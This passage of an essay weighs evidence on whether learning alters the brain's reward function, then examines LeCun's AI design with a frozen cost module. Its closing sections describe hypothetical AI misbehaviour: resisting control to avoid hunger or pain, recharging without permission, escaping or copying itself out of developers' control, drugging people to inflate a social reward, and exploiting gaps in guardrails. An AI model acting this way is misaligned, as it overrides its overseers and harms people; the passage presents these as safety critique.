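| Skin conductance (sweating) | 1.55 |
| Heart rate | 0.78 |

People whose heart rate fell more also tended to report a larger drop in distress, though the correlation was modest (0.35). Wanting to give the expected answers is unlikely to slow the heart, so more than their answers had changed. That motive could still have exaggerated the change in ratings, which was the largest change measured. Sweating and heart rate measure arousal, and a person can become calmer without finding a picture any less unpleasant.

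For pain, a choice with real consequences would be a stronger check. Researchers could have people reappraise heat on one patch of skin but not on another, then let them choose which patch would receive ten more pulses. Someone who had reported less pain only to be polite would have no reason to choose the reappraised patch.

### Cues for money, cigarettes and food

Experiments on pleasure and appetite mostly measure the response to a cue. Delgado, Gillis and Phelps (2008), in *Regulating the expectation of reward via cognitive strategies*, taught 15 people that a square of one colour could bring them $4 and a square of another colour never would. Before each square appeared, they were told to think either about what the square meant, such as a possible reward, or about something calming in nature of the same colour, such as the ocean for blue.

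Thinking of nature reduced both the sweating and the striatal activity that the money square normally produced. It did not significantly change the striatum's response to the worthless square, so it had not simply dampened all activity there. However, thinking about the ocean is closer to distraction than to reappraisal, because it does not change what a blue square means. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions relied on general imagery, because a plain square offers little to reinterpret.

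They also did not report how people responded when the money came. Under the standard learning rule, that response could have shown whether the reward function had changed or only the forecast. Suppose the square always brings $4, which has a reward of 4, and thinking about the ocean cuts the response to the square from 4 to 2. If only the forecast has fallen, the money is better than expected and produces a prediction error of 4 − 2 = 2. If the reward function now also gives the money a reward of 2, the error is 2 − 2 = 0, even though the response to the square is the same.

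Kober and colleagues (2010) studied smokers' cravings for cigarettes and food. *Regulation of Craving* describes their task, in which people see a cigarette or food cue and think either about the immediate pleasure of consuming the item or about its long-term harm. Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings* reports that thinking about the harm reduced both cravings by about a third. Activity rose in prefrontal control regions and fell in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by Bownds (2010), the fall in the ventral striatum fully accounted for the link between prefrontal activity and craving.

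Thinking about cancer is closer to true reappraisal, since the smoker sees the cigarette as a cause of lung disease rather than a source of relief. But craving is a form of wanting, so a smoker who craves a cigarette less may still enjoy smoking it as much as before.

A change in what people imagine and a change in their bodily state can both reduce craving. In *Behavioral and neural markers of cigarette craving regulation*, smokers watched videos of people who were smoking or not smoking, and imagined themselves either in the scene or far away from it. They craved a cigarette less when they imagined being far away, and also when they had just smoked.

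### When the reward arrives

The brain's response to a cue and its response to a reward can involve different regions. Dillon and Pizzagalli (2008) describe a widely used task in which people see a cue for money, press a button and then learn whether they have won. Waiting for the money consistently activates the ventral striatum, whereas receiving it activates parts of the prefrontal cortex. A weaker striatal response to a cue, as in the craving studies, is therefore weak evidence of how pleasurable the reward itself would be.

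Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, came closer to testing the reward itself. People made a series of investments. After each one, they could learn from the reward prediction error and from a second, fictive signal about what they could have earned. Someone who invests $40 out of $100 before the market rises by 10 per cent earns $4, but would have earned $10 by investing everything. Missing out on the other $6 may lead them to invest more next time.

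Reappraisal weakened the influence of the fictive signal on later investments but not that of the reward prediction error. People could apparently learn to care less about what they had missed while responding to their actual earnings as before. If reappraisal had changed how rewarding the money was, the effect of those earnings on the next investment should have changed too. Not finding such a change does not prove that there was none. Money is also a learned reward, so the result may not apply to food or warmth.

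The review *Follow the heart or the head?* says instead that reappraisal can change how people encode rewards. But the experiment it then describes measured risk-taking, not reward encoding. People took fewer risks when they told themselves that a decision was important, which could reflect greater caution without any change in how good winning felt.

None of these experiments asked people to reappraise something pleasant while they were tasting or feeling it. In a simple version, researchers would film people's faces, as they do with rats and babies, while the people sipped a sweet drink and thought about either its flavour or tooth decay. Woo and colleagues' volunteers did reappraise painful heat while they were feeling and rating it. Their study therefore bears more directly on the reward function than the craving studies do, although it doesn't solve the problem of demand effects.

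### A week later

If repeated reappraisal could change the reward function, its effects should remain when people are no longer trying to reappraise. *Getting Over It* (Denny, Inhoff and colleagues, 2015) tested this with upsetting pictures. On the first day, volunteers reappraised one set three times and only looked at another set three times. The next day, in a scanner, they did this once more and also reappraised or looked at new pictures once each. A week later they saw a sample of all these pictures, mixed with unfamiliar ones, for two seconds each and without instructions. The researchers analysed data from 17 of the 22 people they recruited.

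Denny and colleagues found that pictures people had reappraised four times produced less activity in the right amygdala than any other upsetting pictures. A single reappraisal had no detectable lasting effect. Looking at a picture four times without reappraising it did not produce the same reduction, so familiarity alone cannot explain it. There was also no sign that prefrontal control regions were more active when people saw the reappraised pictures, which suggests that people were not reappraising them again. But the researchers did not ask anyone in the final session how the pictures made them feel.

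Later studies have not found the same pattern. *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* (2023) found no overall effect of earlier reappraisal on either amygdala a week later (left P = 0.47, right P = 0.75). *Should we keep some distance from distancing?* (2021) found the reverse of Denny and colleagues' result, and also describes an experiment by Hermann and colleagues in which feelings and amygdala activity changed in opposite directions.

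| Study | Earlier strategy | Amygdala response a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Denny and colleagues | Distancing, four times | Lower on the right |
| Denny and colleagues | Distancing, once | No change |
| *Should we keep some distance from distancing?* | Distancing | Higher on both sides |
| *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* | Distancing or intensifying | No overall change |
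| Hermann and colleagues | Distancing | No change |
| Hermann and colleagues | Giving the picture a new interpretation | Higher, though people felt less bad |

The number of repetitions may explain some of the disagreement, since Denny and colleagues also found no effect after one attempt, but it does not explain why activity would increase. The one clear reduction was found in only 17 people, so a lasting effect on the amygdala remains unproven.

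The evidence from ratings is a little better. In *Regulating the blink*, people still rated reappraised pictures differently when they saw them again, although an earlier study found no such difference after 30 minutes. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people thought about their own bad memories in ways meant to make them feel either better or worse. Half an hour later, the memories they had tried to feel better about were still less intense than those they had tried to feel worse about. The experiment did not include memories that people left alone, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from trying to feel better.

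People may also keep reappraising without being told to. *Bottom-Up and Cognitive Top-Down Emotion Regulation* describes a study in which repeated reappraisal led to less negative feeling a day later, along with stronger responses in prefrontal control regions. Such reappraisal would be a practised skill that still takes effort, rather than a change in what people find unpleasant.

Even if Denny and colleagues' result holds up, it is specific to the pictures people practised on. Unfamiliar upsetting pictures still produced a larger amygdala response, which a general change in the reward function should have dulled too. The volunteers had probably learned a new meaning for each practised picture, just as someone who learns that a bloodstained man in a photograph is an actor is no longer shocked by it. Nobody has run the matching test on Woo and colleagues' volunteers, who had no training before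 the scan. In that test, people would imagine the blanket over many sessions, and researchers would then apply the heat without warning.

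## Does learning change the reward function or only its inputs?

None of the six kinds of evidence clearly shows that learning changed a reward function. For each kind of evidence, the table gives a well-measured change, how long it lasts, how far into the nervous system it reaches, and which of the four kinds of change best explains it. The changes are measured in different units, so the cases can't be ranked by size.

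| Case | Size of change | Duration | Level reached | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pain relief | A cream cut heat pain by 0.53 standard deviations | While the cue or belief lasts | Later pain processing for creams; brainstem and spinal cord in some rodent experiments | Input |
| Acquired tastes | Glucose made rats like a flavour more, by as much as the gap between 3 and 16 per cent sugar | Over a month for aversions, decades for chilli | Unclear, though innate facial reactions sometimes change | Input, or forecast where only wanting changes |
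| Hunger and salt | Rats made 40 times as many licking reactions to strong salt | As long as the shortage | Hypothalamus and forebrain reward regions | State |
| Meditation | Unpleasantness of heat fell 44 per cent, against 13 per cent with a cream | During practice, perhaps longer in experts | Disputed, since the nociceptive signature fell in beginners but not in experts | Input |
| Neurofeedback | Midbrain activity rose, with little reliable effect on pain or craving | Within a session; months untested | Midbrain dopamine region | Forecast |
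| Reappraisal | Pain fell as much as if the heat were about 0.6°C lower | During the effort; a lasting effect is unproven | Nucleus accumbens and prefrontal cortex | Input |

Apart from the salt result, most of the changes depend on a cue, a thought or an effort, which suggests that learning altered the forecast or the input. The hardest cases to explain this way are the trained fingers of Eagen's airmen and the rats that gape at a sweet taste after it has made them ill. But both can be explained without a change in the reward function, for example by a weaker signal from the nerves in the airmen and a prediction of nausea in the rats.

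However, almost any learned change can be called an input change, because almost anything the brain has learned could be an input. The label means little unless people have a separate reward function that takes those inputs, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

### A fixed function in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design, thinks they do. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he divides the brain according to whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless until experience has shaped it. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and includes the amygdala, which LeCun compares to the fixed module in his design. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus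 and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and supplies the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

A companion post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, likens the Steering Subsystem to tax software that spells out which forms each state requires. Evolution has built up a long list of similarly specific rules. For example, when an animal is undernourished, one rule makes it feel hungry, rewards the cortex for getting food, and reduces growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. Under this rule, a starving animal would feel less pain from the same wound without having learned anything.

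These rules need sensory information, and Byrnes argues that the genes could not have wired them to get it from the cortex. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, and makes them run. Neurons in the visual cortex take on their roles through learning, so the genes cannot specify in advance which ones will respond to such a shape. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own sensory processing, including a visual centre in the midbrain (the superior colliculus) and a taste centre in the lower brainstem.

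If fixed circuits cannot read the cortex, it is unclear how a belief about a cream or a memory of food poisoning could affect reward. Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors. As an essay in Asterisk explains, each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps or crying. It starts with connections from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem, keeps those that help it predict the signal, and stops responding to the rest.

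Suppose that one predictor forecasts nausea. After a bad oyster, neurons that represent oysters will activate it, and it will send a warning down to the Steering Subsystem. The fixed circuits need no concept of an oyster to respond to a warning of nausea. In effect, the reward function has a third input, p, for learned predictions:

r = R(x, h, p)

Suppose the fixed rule for drinks is sweetness minus 10 times the predicted chance of nausea. A drink with a sweetness of 5 gives a reward of 5 to a rat that expects no nausea. After an illness, the rat puts the chance of nausea at 0.9, and the same drink gives 5 − 9 = −4. Pain could work in a similar way. Suppose the rule for pain is the severity of the burn plus 4 times the predicted chance of further harm. A burn of severity 6 gives a pain of 9 when that chance is 0.75. A trusted cream that lowers the predicted chance to 0.25 reduces the pain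 to 7, although neither the burn nor the rule has changed.

The fixed circuits can also override a learned prediction. Rats in the salt experiment had learned that the salt lever led to something bad. On Byrnes's theory, another predictor signalled that a salty taste was coming, and because the rats were now short of sodium, a fixed rule could make the lever attractive the first time it reappeared.

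### Evidence from cell types

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that the two subsystems, which work so differently, are also built differently. Their evidence comes from atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes active in each cell. The atlases show the greatest variety deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types, with modest local variations.

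Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by the difference between the two subsystems. A general-purpose learner can grow by copying a standard unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network, so its number of neurons grows faster than its number of cell types. A hard-wired behaviour needs specialised parts. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, timed around breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. So in the steering regions, the number of cell types rises more than proportionally with the number of neurons.

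Stimulation experiments link some of these cells to particular drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a hunger for air. People have reported despair and shame during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. These results are good evidence that the steering regions can produce reward and punishment, though stimulating a cell that only relays a signal from elsewhere could have the same effect.

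The cell types are weaker evidence that the reward function is fixed. They suggest that genes specify the steering regions in detail, but a list of active genes does not show whether experience changes the connections between cells. The explanation also came after the pattern was known. The thalamus is among the regions with the most cell types, but it fits the division awkwardly because Byrnes describes one of its main functions as forming part of the cortex's learning machinery. In a sympathetic essay, Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

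### What can change in the fixed part

Byrnes accepts that the Steering Subsystem can change, but he distinguishes two kinds of plasticity, or lasting change in the brain. In the first, a learning algorithm may adjust millions of connections and can store almost any pattern. In the second, a hard-wired circuit may have only one adjustable connection, which changes in a set way after a particular kind of event, like a counter in a computer program. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many such counters but little or no open-ended learning.

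He gives three examples. In the mouse hypothalamus, Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) found a circuit that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. In the rat hypothalamus, Pereira-Derderian and colleagues (2016) found one that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. The third is in the superior colliculus, which keeps maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned so that an animal looks straight at a flash or a noise. The maps can realign when an animal wears prism glasses that shift its view.

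Realigning the maps changes the inputs to the Steering Subsystem. Changes in the fighting circuit might make victory more rewarding or only make attack more likely. Changes in the salt circuit bear most directly on reward, because they make a rat seek more salt even when its sodium level is normal. Repeated shortages may have this effect by raising the set point for sodium.

Whether such a shift changes the reward function or only the body's state depends on which of the two the set point belongs to. Either way, experience has lastingly altered a circuit that helps determine how much salt an animal seeks. The animal could still want more salt without liking it more. The change is also narrow, since this circuit could not give a rat a taste for something unrelated to salt, such as coffee.

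Chen and Macosko also accept that the steering regions change, and list puberty, body fat and dominance among the triggers. They compare the changes to updating variables in a program whose code stays the same. The comparison fits puberty reasonably well, which alters drives on a schedule that evolution has largely set.

Taste aversion is harder to describe as a counter because an animal can learn to avoid many different flavours, which requires a store that can link almost any flavour with illness. If the store is in the cortex or amygdala, a learned prediction of nausea can explain the aversion. If it is in the brainstem or hypothalamus, the reward machinery itself contains something close to open-ended learning. Byrnes has mentioned taste aversion as a possible exception for this reason, but does not know where the store is.

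### Reward computed from goals

The rival view is that people have no separate, fixed reward function, because the brain works out what is rewarding from its current goals and circumstances. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) start from what they call the reward paradox. A program playing a video game receives a score from the game, but an animal receives only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out how good they are.

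Juechems and Summerfield doubt that a rule hard-wired by evolution could account for everything that affects value. For example, a hamburger may be worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam. Standard reinforcement learning can treat hunger as part of the environment, but a moral conviction is harder to treat that way.

They extend the homeostatic formula, in which reward is a fall in the distance from a set point. They suggest that people also learn set points for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. Suppose a student who wants to become a lawyer is 8 steps from that goal, and passing an exam brings her to 6, for a reward of 2. If she had decided the day before to become a musician instead, passing the exam would have brought her no closer to her goal and given a reward of 0.

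Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on the smaller of the two counts, so two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. People's choices reflected both the size of each offer and which animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain can evidently compute value relative to a goal learned minutes earlier. But the game paid people for balance, so they could have pursued it only to earn money.

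In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested whether people can learn from arbitrary rewards. Volunteers had to discover which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks a correct press earned a point, and in others it produced an abstract image that the screen had just labelled as the goal, while a wrong press produced a different image. The 54 people in the first experiment learned from the images, but less well than from points, and their performance worsened as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four.

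A second experiment, with 51 people, used simple shapes as goals. People learned better when all the goals shared a distinguishing feature, such as being filled in, than when they had to memorise each one. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a new reward function in working memory, the limited store for information in current use, and then compress it into a simple rule that long-term memory can apply automatically. In another of their experiments, where the goals were consistent, people gradually came to prefer the goal images, which had been neutral at first.

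This is direct evidence that people can learn a rule for turning outcomes into a learning signal, but it does not show that they have changed a basic reward function. People could also tell from the images whether they had pressed the right key, and an unchanging drive to succeed could have made that information rewarding. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether goals alter primary rewards such as food.

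How people judge a reward also depends on what they attend to. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which some people occasionally rated how they felt about the options and others estimated how much reward each would bring. Those who estimated amounts were later less influenced by the context in which they had learned about each option. This result fits both views, because attention could have changed either the reward function or only its inputs.

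Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and models an agent that selects its own reward function. Each goal defines a function that gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for goals that will turn out better than it currently expects, using a score U:

U = V − V̂

V is the value the agent would actually get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its present estimate. If the agent expects 0.3 from a puzzle that would bring 0.8, the score is 0.5. Once the agent has mastered the puzzle and expects 0.8, the score is 0 and the agent moves on to something else. This could explain why people tire of successes they once worked hard for. Gershman also cites a gambling study in which people's momentary happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. But in this model, even an agent that chooses its own rewards does so by a fixed rule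 for scoring goals.

### When any change can count as an input

The fixed-function view has its own problem, because if any memory can be an input, no change in what people enjoy could show that the function had changed. Gershman notes that his agent can also be described as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function and more inputs. Suppose black coffee has a reward of −3 for someone in January and 4 by December. A fixed function can return both numbers if one of its inputs is how many cups the person has drunk.

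Both views can easily describe how songbirds learn to sing. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. On Byrnes's theory, the bird has an innate drive to copy the older bird, and the memorised song is an input. A goal theorist could say that the bird has learned a set point and finds approaching it rewarding.

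Byrnes's theory avoids this problem only because it makes further claims that could be false. It places the reward function in particular parts of the brain and allows only a few, genetically specified changes there. It also holds that the Steering Subsystem's own signals train the predictors that supply learned information. A predictor of nausea should therefore weaken if an animal keeps tasting the flavour without getting sick. If the animal still found the flavour disgusting after hundreds of harmless tastes, a mistaken prediction would be a poor explanation.

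### Why injury, sweetness and starvation keep their force

The goal view has more trouble explaining the body's basic needs. Hunger still hurts a hunger striker, whose goal is not to eat. If reward came only from goals, each missed meal should feel like progress and food should lose its appeal. Six months of eating less sweet food did not change how much Dutch adults liked sweetness. A placebo cream that people believed in left the brain's main nociceptive signature almost unchanged. Newborns, who have had little time to form goals, already prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones.

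Gershman recognises that agents free to choose any reward function might make everything rewarding and live in permanent bliss. He answers that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive for long. This explains why evolution would restrict what people can find rewarding, but an inherited restriction is, in effect, a fixed part of the reward function.

Juechems and Summerfield largely accept this point. They write that dedicated mechanisms undoubtedly exist for needs such as hunger and fatigue, and that it is safe to assume the set points for food and water are innate. They admit they do not know how people compute their other goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes homeostatic theories more broadly, including Juechems and Summerfield's, for relying on evolution to explain where set points and drives come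 from.

Juechems and Summerfield's version of the goal view therefore agrees with Byrnes's theory much more closely about burns and starvation than about ambition. Byrnes holds that all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, so the student's wish to become a lawyer must draw on innate drives, perhaps for status or approval. Juechems and Summerfield suspect that people set such goals partly arbitrarily and partly through social influence and their sense of who they are.

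### An observation that would separate the views

The most informative test would be to block learned signals from reaching the hypothalamus and brainstem, and see whether the original reward returns. Taste aversion is a good candidate because it lasts and alters an innate reaction. Experimenters would make rats ill after a sweet drink, wait until the taste made them gape in disgust, and then temporarily silence the pathways down from the cortex, striatum and amygdala. They would then put the drink into the rats' mouths without warning and record their dopamine neurons and facial reactions.

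With the learned forecasts disabled, the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal should mainly reflect the reward. In the earlier example, the drink had a reward of 5 before the illness and −4 afterwards.

| Account | Expected reward with the learned signals blocked |
|---|---|
| A fixed function with learned inputs | 5, as before the illness |
| Learning has changed the hypothalamus or brainstem | −4, as after the illness |
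| Reward depends entirely on goals held elsewhere in the brain | About 0 |

The experiment would need healthy rats with the same pathways silenced. If they also stopped responding to sugar, the silencing might have disabled the dopamine neurons or the circuits that drive them. Rats without a forebrain still accept some tastes and reject others. This counts against the strongest goal view, but a facial reaction does not show that the brain is producing a signal it can learn from.

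Experimenters could test this in people by replacing the goal images in Molinaro and Collins's task with sips of sweet or bitter liquid. The bitter sip would mean a correct press in some blocks, and the sweet sip would in others. If goals fully determine reward, people should eventually learn equally well from either taste. If bitterness keeps a fixed negative reward, they should continue to learn less well from the bitter sip, even once they no longer have to think about what it means.

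## LeCun's proposal for an AI with an unchangeable cost module

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would show whether animals have a fixed reward function, but an engineer can design a machine to have one. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes such a machine. He thinks getting the whole design to work will probably take many years.

### The modules

The perception module uses readings from cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state would change if the agent took a particular action. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the cost module scores the predicted results. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

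The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of separate frozen terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

Each term is a basic drive, such as pain or hunger, and its weight u sets how much it counts. TC is the trainable critic, which also has weighted terms. It predicts future intrinsic cost and can also score progress towards a subgoal. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Other people could therefore teach a robot to dread an angry voice, but not to enjoy an empty battery, because the intrinsic cost of an empty battery is fixed.

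### A robot with a low battery

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a parcel when its charge falls to 18 per cent. Its hunger term is 0 at a charge of 20 per cent or more and rises by 1 for each percentage point below that. A term in the critic adds 5 for every step that ends with the parcel undelivered.

The perception module estimates the robot's position and charge, and the actor proposes delivering the parcel before recharging. The world model predicts that the charge will be 14, 10 and 6 per cent after the next three steps, and that the robot will deliver the parcel on the second. The hunger cost is 6 + 10 + 14 = 30 and the parcel cost is 5, for a total of 35.

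The actor then tries going to the charger first. The predicted charge is 16, 30 and 45 per cent, so hunger costs only 4, but the parcel costs 15 because it waits throughout. The total of 19 is lower, so the robot turns towards the charger. (In LeCun's design the actor need not try plans one at a time. It can usually calculate which small changes to a plan would lower the cost.)

The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, then looks again and replans. Its memory records each state and the intrinsic cost that followed, and the critic trains on these records. The robot can later reject a plan with a high intrinsic cost without simulating every step.

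The configurator can change the decision by changing the weights. It might reduce the weight on hunger from 1 to 0.2 if the parcel is urgent.

| Plan | Hunger cost | Parcel cost | Total | Total with hunger weighted at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then charge | 30 | 5 | 35 | 11 |
| Charge, then deliver | 4 | 15 | 19 | 15.8 |

The robot now delivers first, although the hunger term itself is the same as before.

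### Why freeze the cost?

LeCun does not explain how a trainable intrinsic cost would lead to the collapse or drift he fears, but the argument is not hard to reconstruct.

The robot's behaviour would collapse if the process that lowers the cost could also change how the cost is calculated. The robot could reduce its hunger by finding a charger or by lowering the battery level at which it gets hungry from 20 per cent to 0. Lowering the threshold is quicker and always works, but the battery would then run out without the robot feeling any discomfort. Similarly, an animal that could lower its own set point would starve without feeling hungry.

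The intrinsic cost corrects the critic's mistakes. If each experience also changed the intrinsic cost slightly, the design would have nothing more basic to correct those changes, and they could add up to a slow drift.

This is a good argument for a narrower rule than LeCun's. It shows that an agent should not be able to adjust its cost in whichever direction makes the cost smaller. A cost that changed in a preset way after a particular event would not collapse like this. For example, repeated salt shortages raise a rat's appetite for salt, which makes the animal harder to satisfy.

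LeCun's design also lets the intrinsic cost vary, because the configurator sets the weights. He suggests that changing the weights may be appropriate, but warns that more complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. However, a weight of 0 switches a drive off, and his equations set no minimum. An engineer could set a minimum weight for terms such as pain, though this would make the agent somewhat less flexible. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. If it also learned which weights to use, learning would change the total that the agent minimises, even though each term stayed fixed.

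The comparison with the brain has a similar weakness, because the amygdala, which LeCun compares to the intrinsic cost, learns. On Byrnes's theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem would be a better match, though experience can adjust some circuits there too.

### What can still change

Freezing the intrinsic cost module keeps its rule fixed, but the information it receives can still change. This hardly matters for a low battery, since a wire from the battery can supply the reading. But LeCun also suggests terms that respond to joy or pain in nearby people, which no simple sensor detects. For those, the robot would have to rely on its perception module, whose outputs can change as it learns.

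Suppose the perception module describes each scene with a list of numbers. Engineers train a joy term and freeze it while the twelfth number tracks smiling. A year later, learning has rearranged the list, and the twelfth number tracks bright lighting. The frozen term now makes the robot comfortable in bright rooms. The engineers could freeze perception as well, but the robot would then struggle to recognise anything new, or they could retrain the joy term, which would then no longer be immutable. On Byrnes's theory, animals largely avoid this problem because the hypothalamus and brainstem have simple senses of their own.

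Errors in the world model can also make the intrinsic cost a poor guide, because the cost module scores imagined states when the robot plans. If the world model wrongly predicts that a broken charger will work, the hunger term correctly scores a future that won't happen. The robot will learn of the mistake from experience, but only after acting on it. Byrnes makes this point in a later essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. For some plans, such as an AI's plan to copy itself out of its developers' control, learning of the mistake afterwards would be too late.

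The same essay gives a human example of a learned forecast overriding a reward. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would score very highly on their reward function. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effect of opioids. Byrnes describes this as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with one's values. Barring an agent from relearning what is pleasant would not stop it from doing something similar, because people who take naltrexone change their reward by deliberately taking a drug rather than by relearning.

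### Byrnes's objections

The costs built into an unchangeable module may also be the wrong ones. Byrnes's essay on LeCun's design argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a capable AI a reason to resist human control. If the warehouse robot realises that people might not recharge it, it can reduce its expected hunger by persuading them to do so or by finding a way to recharge itself without permission. An AI that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it, and a curious AI has a reason to escape people who might leave it with nothing interesting to do.

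This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent changes to its goals. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Removing the three drives would not solve the problem, because an AI may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. Byrnes also doubts that treating AIs well would be enough. People who feel hunger and pain can be good colleagues, but most of them also have innate drives towards kindness and fairness.

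LeCun includes social drives in the intrinsic cost but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. The frozen network in the intrinsic cost predicts a weighted average of these scores.

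An AI could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin until they were delirious and kept thanking it. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the AI wouldn't do something like this, but does not say that it certainly would.

He expects the AI's search for good plans to make such failures more likely. A network that scores ordinary scenes correctly may give absurd scores to scenes unlike any in its training, as in his earlier example of the AI that edits films until odd textures produce a high score. Random actions would rarely produce such a scene, but a planner that compares thousands of possibilities and picks the one with the best score will tend to find the network's mistakes. The critic has the same weakness, since it has to evaluate new plans from past experience. No one can correct the errors of a frozen network, though freezing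 does keep them from getting worse.

Byrnes's criticism of the social drives depends on his guess about how they would work, and a better design might avoid the heroin problem. His argument about hunger and pain relies less on guesswork, because LeCun names those drives and describes how a robot might measure them. But it assumes that the AI can foresee what people will do and has some way to influence them.

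### Guardrails at every step

LeCun (2026) does not mention Byrnes in *World Models*, a lecture given at Brown University in April, but the design he presents suggests a reply. The agent searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In the lecture's diagrams, a task cost scores the final predicted state, while guardrail costs score the predicted states along the way. The agent can therefore reject a plan that would accomplish the task but cause harm in the process.

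Suppose a worker intends to switch off the charger for the night. The warehouse robot predicts that locking the worker out would spare it 200 points of hunger. But a guardrail adds a 1,000-point penalty for confining or excluding a person, so the robot rejects the plan however hungry it is. On this view, drives such as hunger can be safe as long as the guardrails always outweigh them.

The reply works best for guardrails that an engineer can define and measure directly, such as a limit on a robot arm's speed when someone is near. It works less well for harms that are hard to define. If the robot can keep the worker out by parking against the door, and the guardrail doesn't count this as exclusion, the planner will park the robot there. The search that finds errors in a joy network will also find gaps in a guardrail. The world model must also predict the harm correctly, because a guardrail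 can only score the future that the world model predicts.

The 2022 paper also allows the agent to act without planning. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a policy module to imitate the plans it has found, much as a person turns a new skill into a habit. The policy module then chooses actions without consulting the world model or the cost. If the original plans respected the guardrails, the policy module's actions probably will too in familiar situations, but nothing checks them as they happen. An engineer could add such a check, though it would slow the agent somewhat.

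LeCun's lecture advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently from what the agent predicted. Learning would therefore not change the intrinsic cost, as in his 2022 proposal.

### A fixed controller instead of a fixed cost

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a different arrangement, in which one system learns by observing (System A) and another by acting (System B). A third system, System M, controls when each one learns, what data it receives and what internal rewards it pursues. System M responds to signals such as surprise, a face, low energy or pain.

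They write that the objectives organisms pursue "are not fixed". As evidence, they cite critical periods in childhood, when some kinds of learning are especially easy, and the way animals switch between exploring new options and exploiting what they already know. They also note that children learn more from people they trust. These examples mostly concern when, how and from whom an animal learns. None shows that an animal has relearned what hurts, so they do not contradict the idea that the reward function for pain is fixed.

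The controller itself is hard-wired. Dupoux and colleagues concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways to learn at school, but argue that a fixed controller could still support learning from teachers and from imagination. Their design almost reverses the 2022 one, in which the cost terms were frozen and a configurator, which presumably learns, set their weights.

A computer would develop System M by simulating whole lifetimes of agents, perhaps millions of them, scoring each with a fitness function and adjusting what the next agents start with. System M would stay the same during an agent's life but change between generations, roughly as evolution changes animals' drives. People would write only the fitness function and the simulated environments.

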